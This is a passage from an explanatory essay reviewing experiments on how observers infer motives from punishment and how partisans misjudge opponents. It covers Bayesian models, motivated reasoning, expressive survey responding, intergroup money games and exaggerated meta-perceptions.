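*What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) begins with the student protests on American campuses in the spring of 2024. When university leaders suspended protesters, some observers concluded that the protests had broken the norms of safe and respectful behavior, while others concluded that the leaders were biased against the students' cause. Opinion divided just as much when leaders chose not to punish anyone, so declining to punish doesn't protect an authority from being misjudged.

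In their model, observers think that an authority considers three consequences of a punishment: how it benefits or harms the authority, how much it hurts the person punished, and whether it is in proportion to the wrong. The weights the authority gives these represent, respectively, its selfishness, its bias for or against that person, and its concern for justice. Observers infer all three weights, and how wrong the punished act was, from what the authority does.

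For the first three experiments, the researchers recruited 1,254 English-speaking adults in the United States online. To control what participants believed beforehand, they invented societies, acts and punishments. In one story, an authority named Paji catches Tudo "daxing" and may take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Because participants had no existing opinion about daxing, the researchers could tell them it was harmful, tell them it was harmless, or say nothing about it. They could also describe the authority as caring about justice or not. Participants judged the act and the authority's motives before the authority chose a punishment, then again for each of the three possible choices.

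Experiment 1, with 358 people, varied either the wrongness of the act or the authority's concern for justice. When the story said the authority cared about justice but left it unclear whether the act was wrong, participants took punishment as a sign that it was. Punishment raised their ratings of wrongness by about 1.3 points more, on a seven-point scale, than a decision not to punish did. The effect was about half as large when the authority did not care much about justice. When the story said the act was wrong, participants instead revised their opinion of the authority, and their ratings of its concern for justice rose by about 2.2 points more when it punished than when it did not. When the act was harmless, punishing it lowered those ratings by about 1.5 points relative to not punishing, and participants judged the authority to be strongly biased against the person it punished.

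In Experiment 2, 535 people read about authorities who were allies or competitors of the person they caught. Participants learned more about the act when an ally punished it than when a competitor did. In Experiment 3, 361 people read about punishments that harmed the authority's interests, benefited the authority or did neither. The more a choice went against the authority's own interest, the less selfish the authority seemed and the more the authority seemed to care about justice.

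The researchers fitted the model to five of the six stories in Experiment 1 and predicted answers to the sixth, repeating this for each story. They then used the same fitted values to predict the answers of the new participants in Experiments 2 and 3. For comparison, they fitted simpler models that predicted each judgment separately, using the harm to the person punished, with or without the authority's own gain or loss. The table shows how strongly predicted changes in belief correlated with the average changes participants reported.

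| What participants judged | Joint model, story it had not seen (Experiment 1) | Joint model, new participants (Experiments 2 and 3) | Better of two simpler models (Experiments 2 and 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Concern for justice | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Bias | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Selfishness | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The model predicted selfishness badly in Experiment 1, where the authority never gained or lost anything by punishing, so selfishness ratings changed little. The model also failed to predict that participants in Experiment 3 would think unjust authorities were more selfish, whatever those authorities gained. As with the aliens and food trucks, the correlations are with average ratings, so they don't show that individuals agreed. But the simpler models, which treat what observers learn about the act separately from what they learn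 about the authority, did worse on all four judgments. People seem to have judged the act and the authority together.

A separate experiment tested whether seeing the same punishments would bring people with different views closer to agreement. The researchers told one group of 57 people that daxing was harmful and wrong, and another group of 56 that it was harmless. Neither group learned anything about the authority. A third group, of 52 people, read that the authority cared about justice but heard nothing about daxing. Everyone then read that, on each of four consecutive days, the authority had harshly punished somebody for daxing.

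The people who had thought daxing wrong and those who had trusted the authority ended up agreeing, with average ratings that differed by 0.05 points on the act and 0.3 on the authority's concern for justice. The first two groups, who had disagreed about daxing itself, were still 2.0 points apart on whether it was wrong and had moved 1.7 points apart on whether the authority cared about justice. These two groups had started equally uninformed about the authority and read the same account of it.

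Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the example of the five laws. It is good evidence of cause and effect because the researchers created the disagreement themselves, though the groups were small and the authority acted only four times. The researchers also used the answers from Experiment 1 to look at people who value obedience to authority and want rule-breakers punished. Before the authority had done anything, these people tended to think it more just and the act more wrong than others did, and the difference remained after the authority harshly punished an act that was only somewhat wrong. The difference persisted or grew when the researchers simulated four more punishments, but that result comes from the model, not from participants.

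An authority that understands how divided observers reason might choose its punishments with their reactions in mind, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. *A computational model of strategic punishment in divided societies* simulates one authority that punishes to change its audience's moral beliefs and another that punishes to protect its own reputation. Observers who suspect that an authority is protecting its reputation must weigh that motive against the others.

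### What "rational" leaves open

In these models, "rational" describes how observers revise their beliefs, not whether the beliefs are true. Radkani and colleagues make this explicit in the debunking paper, and their model works the same way whether the authority rejects a false claim or a true one. In the example of the five laws, at most one of the observers is close to the truth about the party, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which. A person who is wrong about the laws will reach a false belief about the people who proposed them, even if he reasons correctly.

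There is also a dispute about how much polarization this kind of model can justify. In *Rational Polarization*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst points out that under standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present opinion must equal the average of the opinions he might hold later, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. This is called the martingale property. If he expects to think worse of a party next year, and trusts the reasoning that will get him there, he should think worse of it now. The second observer satisfies this condition. Before the first law, he gives the party a 43% chance of proposing it. He will put "principled" at 30% if it does and 65% if it doesn't, and the weighted average is 50%, his present estimate. He therefore can't predict that he will become more hostile.

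Real partisans can often predict how their beliefs will change. Dorst argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that this is because people sort themselves by ideology. A voter usually knows roughly what the other party will propose next year, so on the standard Bayesian account his opinion of the party should already reflect those proposals. The example of the five laws can therefore explain how two voters came to hold opposite views of a party's motives, but it doesn't explain so well why they would move further apart each time the party did what both expected. Dorst rejects the standard assumptions instead of concluding that such people are irrational, and defends a different account of rational belief.

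Other work sets limits on this disagreement. Danenberg's *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) finds that public information can drive Bayesian observers apart on every issue at once, but that Bayesian reasoning rules out stronger forms of polarization, which involve more than the observers' views on each issue taken separately. *Change My View?* (2026) describes a related model by Freeborn, in which people who see identical evidence can split into factions because of their priors alone, even though their beliefs taken as a whole grow closer. The two observers of the five laws show how this can happen. They came to opposite verdicts on the party but never disagreed about what a beneficial law would show.

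These models depend most on the assumption that all observers share the same theory of how principled and hostile parties, or fair and biased authorities, behave, but Democrats and Republicans may hold different theories. If one voter thinks a hostile party would propose popular laws to win power and another thinks it would propose cruel ones, the same proposal could push their views of the party's motives apart even if they agreed about its merits. An audit of the laws would not resolve that disagreement.

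The models also don't explain where the first disagreement comes from. The groups in the debunking simulations are 60 points apart before the authority does anything, and the participants who thought daxing was harmless did so because the experimenters told them it was. Radkani and colleagues say that the initial difference could be rational, if the groups have seen different evidence, or irrational, if people believe whatever flatters them. In either case, people can then reason carefully from it to other beliefs that support it. So a voter may reach a low opinion of the other party by reasoning soundly from a belief that he holds for bad reasons.

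The researchers also used strangers and made-up acts to control what participants believed, so participants had no ties to the authority or to anyone who did the acts. The results show that people can disagree about an authority's motives without any loyalty to defend. Loyalty may still play a part when people judge a real party. To find out, researchers would have to measure what Democrats and Republicans believe about a policy's effects before its sponsors act, then see whether their judgments of the sponsors' motives differ by more than those beliefs explain.

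## Motivated reasoning, one-sided exposure and insincere survey answers

The two observers of the five laws reached opposite views of a party because they disagreed about its laws. They weighed the evidence fairly, saw the same acts and said what they believed. Real partisans may do none of these things. In motivated reasoning, a person concludes something partly because she wants it to be true. In one-sided exposure, she sees her own group's affection every day and the rival group mostly when it is fighting, and judges both by what she has seen. In expressive responding, she gives a harsh survey answer about the other party to show support for her own, whatever she privately thinks.

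These explanations make different predictions. If motivated reasoning is the cause, people should favor a flattering conclusion even when the evidence doesn't support it. If one-sided exposure is the cause, people's judgments should change when they see more of the other side's ordinary life. If people are only giving insincere answers to support their party, the gap between the parties' answers should shrink when a wrong answer costs them money.

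### Messages that carry no information

Suppose a Republican trusts a report that crime rose under President Obama, and a Democrat doesn't. The Republican may be engaging in motivated reasoning, but she may also have had reasons to expect the rise, and it is sensible to trust a source more when it agrees with well-founded beliefs. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2022) designed an experiment that rules out the second explanation.

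In June 2018 he asked Americans on Mechanical Turk questions with numerical answers, such as the murder and manslaughter rate in Obama's last year as president. Each participant gave the number she thought equally likely to be too high or too low, which is the median of her beliefs. She then read that the true answer was greater than her guess, or that it was less. This message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong, and she had to say how likely it was to have come from True News. Bayes' rule, written in odds, gives her answer:

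$$\frac{P(\text{True} \mid \text{“greater”})}{P(\text{Fake} \mid \text{“greater”})} = \frac{P(\text{answer above guess})}{P(\text{answer below guess})} \times \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{Fake})}$$

True News sends "greater" only when the answer is above her guess, and Fake News sends it only when the answer is below. She has just said that the answer is equally likely to be above or below her guess, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the message should not change her opinion of the source. The same holds for a "less" message. Because each message refers to the participant's own guess, it doesn't matter that Democrats and Republicans start with different guesses. A person who generally gives too much or too little weight to evidence should also treat the two messages alike.

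In Thaler's model, a motivated reasoner multiplies these odds by an extra factor:

$$e^{\varphi\,[m(\text{True}) - m(\text{Fake})]}$$

Here $m$ is how much the person wants the message to be true or false, and $\varphi$ is her susceptibility to such wishes. If $\varphi$ is 0, the factor is 1 and she follows Bayes' rule. The experiment measures only the combined effect, so it can't distinguish a very susceptible person with a weak wish from a less susceptible one with a strong wish.

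The main results come from 897 people who passed the attention checks and preferred one party. On nine political topics, they rated messages that suited their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't (standard error 0.6). The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine topics. Ratings of messages on neutral topics, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, fell in between. The estimated gap was about 4 points for someone who barely preferred one party, and about 14 for someone who rated the parties 100 points apart on a 100-point scale. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main results.

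On average, participants rated welcome messages about 62% likely to be true and unwelcome ones about 53%, a modest gap of nine points. Wishful thinking would produce this gap if it multiplied the odds that a welcome message was true by about 1.2 and divided the odds for an unwelcome one by 1.2. But small distortions can add up. If two partisans began at 50% on whether a party was principled, and each distorted five uninformative acts in a row by that factor in opposite directions, one would end at about 72% and the other at 28%. After ten acts they would be at 87% and 13%. Thaler did not test this, and his questions were about facts, not motives. The closest he came to measuring judgments of opponents was a question about whether Democrats or Republicans had done better on the quiz.

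Thaler also considered whether participants were just expressing support for their party. Accurate answers earned them points, and each point raised their chance of a $10 bonus. Half of them could revise their guess after reading the message, and they were more likely to follow it when it suited their party. Thaler argues that someone who only wanted to make a political statement would have done so with their first guess and would have no reason to move further. This is good evidence of sincerity, though it doesn't rule out participants who exaggerate their support a little more each time they are asked.

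### Blame for the pandemic

Thaler's experiment shows that motivation can distort judgment when prior beliefs don't matter. Prior beliefs usually do matter in politics, and Graham and Singh (2023), in *An Outbreak of Selective Attribution*, tested whether they or motivation has more influence on whom people blame. Voters tend to credit their own party's leaders for good outcomes and excuse them for bad ones. Most researchers had seen this as a sign of motivated reasoning. Graham and Singh proposed instead that voters reason from beliefs about competence. Someone who thinks a president governs well will find it plausible that he caused a success and that something else caused a failure.

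In surveys from March 8 to April 12, 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Democrats and Republicans changed their estimates of the danger and their own behavior in nearly the same way. But Democrats' blame of President Trump rose by 0.79 points on a four-point scale, while Republicans' rose by 0.26.

Graham and Singh then ran three experiments, two under Trump and one under President Biden, in which they gave people either good or bad news about the pandemic. Republicans and Democrats revised their views of how the country was doing by about the same amount, but drew opposite conclusions about the president. In October 2020, Republicans who read good news held Trump more responsible than those who read bad news, by 10% of the scale, while Democrats who read good news held him less responsible, by 6%.

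To compare the two explanations, the researchers measured how strongly people identified with a party, for example by whether they said "we" when talking about it, and how competent they thought the president was. When a regression included both, beliefs about competence predicted how people used the news. The effect of party identity was about a fifth as large, too small to distinguish from chance. Within each party, people who identified with it more strongly were no more selective than others.

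Graham and Singh also point to people whose party and beliefs conflict. In 1998, 67% of Republicans approved of President Clinton's handling of the economy. Republicans who thought the economy was doing well tended to hold him more responsible for it, as Democrats did, although this was statistically significant in only one of three analyses. Party loyalty should have led these Republicans to give him less credit.

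In the third experiment, the researchers told some participants to consider the questions evenhandedly because they would have to justify their answers. This should weaken motivated reasoning, but the estimated change in the partisan difference was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.022. The difference was 0.068, so the instruction is unlikely to have eliminated it, but the experiment could have missed a reduction by half.

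Motivation may also have shaped the beliefs about competence, as Graham and Singh acknowledge. The two measures were strongly correlated under Trump (0.75), and voters asked whether Trump or Biden is more competent may partly be reporting which one they like. Graham and Singh's results are therefore compatible with Thaler's, since a voter may distort each piece of news slightly for years and then reason quite fairly from the resulting opinion. The evidence favors prior beliefs as the main influence at the moment of judgment, at least for blame. Whether a president caused an outcome is a different question from why he acted, but a belief that a party means well could work in the same way as a belief that it governs well.

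### What each side sees of the other

Waytz and colleagues suggest that love is harder to see in a rival group than in one's own. People express affection mostly among family and friends, but they tend to show anger in front of competitors, and anger tends to attract attention. A Democrat might see other Democrats drive a sick volunteer to the hospital, but see Republicans mostly in arguments.

Suppose that members of a party show affection for each other 100 times in a month and hostility toward their rivals 100 times. A supporter sees 60 of the affectionate acts and 30 of the hostile ones. An opponent sees 5 and 30. If $v_L$ and $v_H$ are the proportions of loving and hateful acts that an observer sees, the share of love in what he sees is

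$$\frac{v_L \times 100}{v_L \times 100 + v_H \times 100}$$

This is 67% for the supporter and 14% for the opponent. Neither wants to distort the evidence, and both have counted correctly, but the true share is 50%. The opponent could correct his estimate if he knew that he saw only 5% of the affection and 30% of the hostility, since $5/0.05$ and $30/0.30$ are both 100. One-sided exposure misleads people only if they forget how much they don't see. Bayesian observers who had seen different evidence would allow for what they had missed if they knew how the evidence reached them.

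Under the visibility explanation, people with friends in the other party should attribute less hatred to it. Someone who belongs to neither party and sees both only in news about their fights should think both hateful, even though he has no wish to. Waytz and colleagues did not measure how often their participants met the other side, or vary what they saw of it. They say their results are consistent with both visibility and motivated reasoning, and leave it to future research to separate the contributions of the two explanations. In support of motivated reasoning, they note that people tend to deny that rivals have values such as love because this makes it easier to justify harming them.

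Waytz and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of one-sided exposure when they had some Israelis imagine a typical Palestinian's family love and grief, which outsiders rarely see. The exercise changed neither love nor hate ratings. Statistics in the paper's supplement imply about 140 usable answers in each of the three groups, so an effect as large as the one money had on Americans would very probably have appeared.

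The result is some evidence against the idea that people only need a reminder that their opponents love their families. It is weaker evidence against one-sided exposure, because imagining an affectionate act differs from seeing one, and a careful reasoner shouldn't change her mind because of something she was told to imagine. The Israelis were also asked about love *of Palestine* as a motive for supporting rocket fire, and someone can accept that a man loves his children and still think he supports the rockets out of hatred.

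### A prize for the most accurate answer

In their fifth study, Waytz and colleagues tested whether money would change Americans' judgments. They recruited 331 Democrats and Republicans on Mechanical Turk, about 20% of them Republicans, and excluded people who placed themselves between the two parties. Participants rated their own party's love and hate, then the opposing party's, using the seven-point scale from the first study.

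Before the second set of ratings, the researchers told all participants that they would compare the answers with what people in the opposing party had said about their own motives. They also told a randomly chosen half that the participant who most accurately indicated "the correct responses of the OPPOSING PARTY" would receive a $12 bonus. The table shows the average ratings. The Democrats' averages are approximate because they were calculated from the overall figures and the Republicans' ratings.

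| Who was rated | Love | Hate | Love minus hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, everyone | 4.66 | 4.09 | +0.57 |
| Own party, Republicans only | 4.02 | 4.23 | −0.21 |
| Own party, Democrats only | 4.82 | 4.06 | +0.76 |
| Opposing party, no prize | 3.89 | 5.27 | −1.38 |
| Opposing party, prize offered | 4.70 | 4.35 | +0.35 |

Participants saw much more hate than love in the opposing party when there was no prize, but slightly more love than hate when there was one. The prize affected Democrats and Republicans similarly. With a prize, ratings of the opposing party look similar to the ratings people gave their own party (4.70 for the opposing party and 4.66 for their own on love, and 4.35 and 4.09 on hate).

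But that comparison makes the prize look more effective than it was. About four-fifths of the participants were Democrats judging Republicans, and Republicans rated their own party less favorably than Democrats rated theirs. When the self-ratings are weighted to match this mix, the averages participants were trying to predict are about 4.2 for both love and hate. The prize reduced the overestimate of hate from 1.1 points to 0.15, but it turned a 0.3-point underestimate of love into a 0.5-point overestimate. These figures are rough because the Republican averages come from only about 66 people.

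One explanation for the change is that participants thought harder. Waytz and colleagues cite research in which money led people to take others' perspectives and read their emotions more accurately, but note that payment has sometimes made people less accurate. With about 164 people competing for one prize, the offer was worth an average of seven cents each. That gave participants little financial incentive to think harder, though people may value winning for its own sake.

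The prize may instead have discouraged cheering. Someone who privately thought the other party moderately hostile might exaggerate its hostility when nothing depended on the answer, and stop when an accurate answer might win the prize. If so, the prize should also lower people's ratings of their own party's love. The study can't test this because people gave those ratings before they were offered the prize.

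Participants could also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Someone who reads, just before or after rating the other party, that there is a correct answer and a reward for finding it may suspect that the obvious answer is wrong. They would then naturally guess that a kinder answer is right.

The prize may also have changed people's ratings without any dishonesty, extra thought or wish to please, because it rewarded them for predicting what their opponents *say* about their own motives. A Democrat who firmly believes that hatred drives the Republican Party may also believe that few Republicans would admit it. She would give a high hate rating when she thinks the question is about motives, and a lower one when she is trying to win. The researchers told both groups about the comparison with opponents' answers, but only the prize gave participants a reason to act on it. Participants overestimated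 how much love their opponents would claim, which fits this explanation but also fits an attempt to give the kinder answer.

Participants offered the prize were also more optimistic that the parties could resolve their disputes (3.52 against 3.14 on a seven-point scale) and less inclined to see the other party's character as fixed. Waytz and colleagues take this as a sign that the prize did more than change the ratings for a moment. The result counts against simple partisan cheering, since the prize did not reward optimistic answers. But participants might also have given such answers to please the researchers or to be consistent with the ratings they had just given. The prize did not significantly change participants' willingness to negotiate with the other party.

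### Whether people mean what they tell surveys

Researchers have more often paid respondents for accurate answers in studies of political facts. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) describes a panel survey by Matthew Graham. After Trump won the 2024 election, Republicans began to rate the economy much higher and Democrats much lower. Each group's ratings moved in its own party's favor, so one might doubt that respondents meant them.

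In April and May 2025, Graham asked more than 2,800 Americans to predict figures for economic growth, unemployment and inflation that the government had not yet published. Participants could not look up the answers, so they had to rely on their general impression of the economy. He offered some of them $2 for a correct prediction. Republicans were 0.44 standard deviations more positive than Democrats without the offer and 0.38 with it, and the change in the gap was not statistically significant.

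The offer of payment made people try harder. They spent more time on the questions and were more likely to look for information. But they still reached partisan answers, and the reasons they wrote down beforehand differed little from those of people who weren't paid. Graham concluded that the gap was mostly genuine, though he said that one study couldn't rule out small effects.

Graham's panel concerned the economy, not anyone's motives, so it can't show whether people sincerely believe that the other party acts from hate. It does suggest how much payment normally changes answers. His offer reduced the partisan gap by about 14%, and in earlier experiments, treatments meant to discourage expressive answers reduced such gaps by about a quarter on average. In the study by Waytz and colleagues, the prize reversed the gap between love and hate. Expressive answers can explain only part of so large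 a change, unless people exaggerate far more about motives than about facts. They might well do so, because a claim about someone's hatred is harder to check than a growth rate. But Graham and Yair, in *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, note that some studies found no expressive responding even on politically sensitive questions.

Graham also distinguishes two behaviors that researchers call expressive responding. A person may lie, or may sincerely turn a mixed impression into a partisan answer because the facts that favor her party come to mind more easily. The second behavior is close to motivated reasoning, and she may judge the other party the same way when she votes.

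### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

Paying people for accurate answers can't by itself separate these explanations, because the prospect of losing money might reduce wishful thinking as well as insincere answers. The table shows what each explanation would predict in four experiments on motives.

| Experiment | Sound reasoning from different beliefs | Motivated reasoning | One-sided exposure | Expressive responding |
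|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare partisans who agree about what a party's policies do | Gap disappears | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| Use Thaler's messages to say that opponents are more, or less, hostile than one guessed | Equal trust in both | More trust in "more hostile" | Equal trust in both | More trust in "more hostile", unless paid |
| Show randomly chosen scenes of opponents' ordinary lives | Little change | Little change | Ratings soften, most among people with few contacts on the other side | Little change |
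| Pay for predicting what opponents do | Little change | Gap may shrink | Little change | Gap shrinks |

The last experiment would need a measure of motive that doesn't depend on what opponents say about themselves. The games Weisel and Böhm used would work, because players chose between helping their own group and harming a rival. A Democrat who expects Republicans to say they are motivated by love but act out of hate could then give that answer and still win the prize.

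Two changes to the prize study would also help. Researchers could pay some participants for correctly predicting what the other party says and others for correctly predicting how it behaves. If only the first offer softened the ratings, the original result would mostly reflect a change in the question participants were answering. Researchers could also pay for accurate ratings of participants' own party. People who had been cheering for their side should then rate it as less motivated by love, while people trying to give the kinder answer would have no reason to lower their ratings.

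More than one explanation may apply to the same person, and they can reinforce each other. A voter who wants to think badly of the other party may choose news that shows it at its worst, then draw a fair conclusion from what she has watched. An experiment that only showed her more of her opponents' ordinary lives might change her mind, but it would not explain why she hadn't seen them before.

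## How accurate the attributions are, and what correcting them does

Researchers can't observe motives directly, so they can't easily check whether partisans are right about each other's. They can ask people why they act, but people don't always know, and those who do may prefer a flattering answer. In the first study by Waytz and colleagues, Americans said their own party was motivated more by love than by hate. Yet *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides* (Puryear, Kubin and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which Americans report hating the opposing party more than they love their own. Both could be true, since someone can detest the other party and still campaign out of loyalty to their own. But people may also find it easier to admit a strong dislike than to admit acting on it.

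Researchers have used two substitutes for a direct measure of motives. In some experiments they give people choices that cost money, and design the options so that a wish to help and a wish to harm lead to different choices. In surveys they ask partisans what the other side thinks or feels, then compare the guesses with what the other side says. The experiments come closer to measuring motives, because the surveys mostly measure attitudes (likes, dislikes and opinions), which may not be why people act as they do.

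### Games that separate helping from harming

In the games that Weisel and Böhm used, two groups of three people make choices that affect each other's money. For example, a supporter of the German Greens might play alongside two other Greens against three supporters of the conservative Christian Democratic Union (CDU). She can keep €40, or give it up so that each of the three Greens, herself included, receives €20. Giving costs her €20 but leaves the Greens €20 better off as a group. The table shows the effects of four choices, although no version of the game offers all of them.

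| Her choice | Herself | Each of the other two Greens | Each of the three CDU supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the money | +€40 | 0 | 0 |
| Help the Greens and harm the CDU supporters | +€20 | +€20 | −€20 |
| Help the Greens only | +€20 | +€20 | 0 |
| Help everyone | +€20 | +€20 | +€20 |

In the simplest version, the ambiguous game, she can either keep the money or give it in a way that helps the Greens and harms the CDU supporters. If she gives, nobody can tell whether she wanted to help the Greens or hurt the CDU supporters, just as support for an air strike can come from either motive. The harm game adds the option of helping only the Greens, which costs her the same and does them as much good. If she still takes money from the CDU supporters, she must want them to lose or want the Greens to finish ahead. In the help game, which Weisel and Böhm devised, she can keep the money, help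 only the Greens, or help all six players at no extra cost.

If all six players choose the harmful gift, each gains €60 from their own side, loses €60 because of the other side and ends up with nothing. If all six help only their own side, each ends up with €60, and if all six keep the money, each has €40.

Weisel and Böhm ran the games online with 395 fans of four German football clubs, and paid six, drawn at random, according to their choices. In the ambiguous game 58% gave their money up, compared with 83% in the other two games, so some fans seem to have held back when they could help their side only by hurting the other. In the harm game, 56% helped their own side without harming the other and 23% took money from their opponents. In earlier experiments with strangers placed in groups that meant nothing to them, only about 4 to 6% chose to do harm.

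These fans were about as likely to take money from three fans of their own club as from three fans of its greatest rival, so the 23% may reflect a desire to win the game rather than hatred. Rivalry mattered more in the help game, where 35% of fans withheld help that would have cost them nothing, and 60% did so when facing fans of their club's greatest rival.

The second study involved 1,550 students who supported one of Germany's four mainstream parties. Again, more of them gave when they didn't have to harm anyone (68%, compared with 36% in the ambiguous game). Rivalry between the mainstream parties made a clear difference only in the help game. The students treated supporters of the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) much more harshly. In the harm game, about half of the students who gave chose the gift that took money from NPD supporters. In the help game, 85% of those who gave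 refused to help them.

Judging by their behavior in the games, a Green who thinks that CDU supporters mostly want to hurt people like her would probably be wrong. An NPD supporter who thought the same of mainstream voters would be right about roughly half of those who gave. The researchers excluded the few NPD supporters who replied, so the results don't show how NPD supporters would have treated anyone else.

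The games are still an indirect test of motive attributions, because Weisel and Böhm did not ask players to predict what the other side would do. The players also had only €20 or €40 at stake, and only a few of them were paid. But the difference between the harm game and the help game does matter for judging politicians, because many political acts withhold help. A legislator who votes against a spending bill refuses money to patients rather than taking it from them, and hostility is more likely to show up in refusals like that. Her refusal also saves public money, though, which is a decent reason that players in the help game didn't have.

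### Disliking a party without harming it

Negative partisanship is the idea that voters are moved more by dislike of the other party than by attachment to their own. Surveys often measure these feelings with a "thermometer", on which people rate a party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Testing the idea with a thermometer requires knowing which rating is neutral. Suppose a voter rates her own party 70 and the other party 15. If 50 is neutral, she dislikes the other party by 35 points and likes her own by 20. But if she gives 40 to people she has no feelings about, she likes her own party by 30 and dislikes the other by 25, which reverses the conclusion.

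Even a correct comparison would only describe her feelings, not whether she votes to help her own party or to hurt the other, and strong dislike doesn't always lead people to do harm. In two preregistered studies with 1,354 American partisans, Tappin and McKay (2019), *Moral Polarization and Out-Party Hostility in the US Political Context*, measured how differently participants judged the moral character of the two parties' supporters. They also gave participants opportunities to be mildly hostile toward the other party.

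The difference in moral judgments was large, possibly larger than earlier studies had found for other traits. But its association with hostile behavior was probably small, and even the participants with the most lopsided judgments seemed reluctant to act on them. Tappin and McKay used unrepresentative samples and drew conclusions about the average partisan, so there could be a few very hostile people. Still, the result suggests that a voter who hears an opponent call her party immoral would often be wrong to conclude that he wants to hurt its members.

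*The evolving study of political polarization* notes that psychologists who study political division seldom compare the two sides' policy preferences directly. They more often measure emotional distance and meta-perceptions, which are people's beliefs about what the other group thinks of theirs.

### Comparing beliefs about opponents with what opponents say

In an early comparison of this kind, *Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict* (Chambers, Baron and Inman, 2006) asked 199 University of Iowa students with strong views for or against legal abortion how far they favored four values. Supporters of legal abortion often cite two of the values (a woman's right to decide about reproduction, and freedom from government interference), and opponents cite the other two (the value of human life, and a moral code of sexual responsibility). The students then estimated the views of a typical person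 on the other side.

The two sides did disagree about all of this, most of all about the first pair of values. But people overestimated the disagreement most on the values that mattered most to them. Supporters of legal abortion underestimated how much their opponents valued women's freedom, and opponents underestimated how much supporters valued human life. Opponents of legal abortion were somewhat less accurate overall. The researchers also surveyed 361 members of groups campaigning for legal abortion. These campaigners had heard a great deal from their opponents, yet they saw even more disagreement over their own core values than the students on their side did. The researchers did not survey campaigners on the other side.

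A smaller study of 88 students found the same pattern for Republicans and Democrats. Republicans overestimated the disagreement more on crime prevention and a strong military, and Democrats on public education and social inequality. Students who belonged to neither party saw less disagreement between the parties on these core values than partisans did.

Values are closer to motives than dislike is, because people often act to promote what they value. Someone who thinks her opponents place no value on women's freedom will tend to see their campaign as an attack on it, not as the result of weighing it against something else. She has made the same mistake as an observer who sets $w$, the legislator's concern for the patients, too low. But it is easy to say that one favors "the value of human life", and few people would say otherwise. Measuring how much someone values it would require finding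 out what he would give up for it, which the questionnaire did not cover.

Most later research has asked people how much they think the other side dislikes them. In *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans* (2020), Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,056 Americans and followed a second group of 2,707. Participants rated how much they liked members of the other party and how "evolved" and "civilized" they thought them. The last two ratings measured dehumanization, or seeing people as less than fully human. Participants also estimated how the average member of the other party would rate theirs.

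Democrats and Republicans disliked and dehumanized each other about equally, but each party thought the other's dislike and dehumanization were about twice as strong as they were. At least 70% of each party overestimated them, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Democrats and Republicans Dislike Each Other Far Less Than Most Believe*. The strongest liberals and conservatives overestimated them the most.

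The same survey found that people also overestimated how much the parties disagree over policy. *The Divide Between Political Parties Feels Big*, a Behavioral Scientist article by members of the research team, gives the example of a scale from 0 (borders completely closed to immigrants) to 100 (completely open). Republicans averaged 25 and Democrats 61, a gap of 36 points, but members of both parties imagined a gap about twice as large.

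People who thought the other party felt more contempt for them wanted more distance from its members. They were also more willing to support policies that broke democratic norms to favor their own party, such as shutting down the other party's news outlets. In this study, Moore-Berg and colleagues did not try to correct the misperceptions, so they can't tell whether the beliefs caused these attitudes.

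### Expecting opponents to object

Lees and Cikara (2019), in *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, asked about reactions to scenarios in which one party tries to change a rule in a way that could hurt the other, for instance by making a sitting governor from the other party disclose their taxes. Some participants read that their own party was doing this and estimated how much a member of the other party would dislike it. Others read that the other party was doing it to theirs and said how much they disliked it. All answered on sliding scales from 1 to 100.

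The 408 partisans in the first experiment greatly overestimated how much their opponents disliked the act, opposed it and found it unacceptable. Democrats and Republicans were about equally wrong. Their estimates were no more accurate when the researchers replaced the parties' names with "Party A" and "Party B". Participants couldn't have learned anything about these unnamed parties from experience, so they seem to have applied a general idea of how rival parties react.

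The error also depended on the situation. When one party proposed something that would benefit the other, people estimated the other side's reaction accurately. In an experiment about conflicts between men and women over issues such as opening a single-sex school choir to both, women overestimated how much men would object. Men's estimates of women's reactions were nearly correct, but mainly because women objected more strongly than men did.

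In a larger experiment, with 536 people matched to the American population on age, education and other characteristics, Lees and Cikara also asked some participants how a fellow member of their own party would react to the other party's act. These estimates were too high as well, but by less than the estimates for opponents. So part of the error about opponents is a general tendency to think other people are angrier than they are.

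Puryear and colleagues found that people also overestimate how readily their opponents accept wrongs that nearly everyone condemns, such as embezzlement, animal abuse, homicide and watching child pornography. In a survey of 240 Democrats and 106 Republicans, participants called an average of 6.60 of seven such acts immoral. They expected the average member of their own party to call 6.62 immoral, and the average opponent only 5.28. About 9% of Democrats said that cheating on a spouse was acceptable, but 27% of Republicans thought that the average Democrat would say so. About 11% of Republicans said it was acceptable, but 38% of Democrats thought that the average Republican would say so.

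Another 700 people, chosen to match the country on age, gender and ethnicity, estimated the percentage of each party that accepted such acts. They put it at 22.8% for the other party and 13.2% for their own. Participants in the earlier survey accepted only about 6% of the acts, so these estimates were probably about 17 points too high for opponents and seven points too high for their own party. Puryear and colleagues point out that people often overestimate small percentages, so perhaps ten of the 17 points reflect a belief about opponents in particular. The comparison is rough because the two samples differed.

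Participants who could earn $0.50 for accurate estimates gave a figure for opponents only about three points lower, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The $12 prize in the study by Waytz and colleagues had a much larger effect on ratings of love and hate. A question about embezzlement may be less open to reinterpretation than one about what the other party feels.

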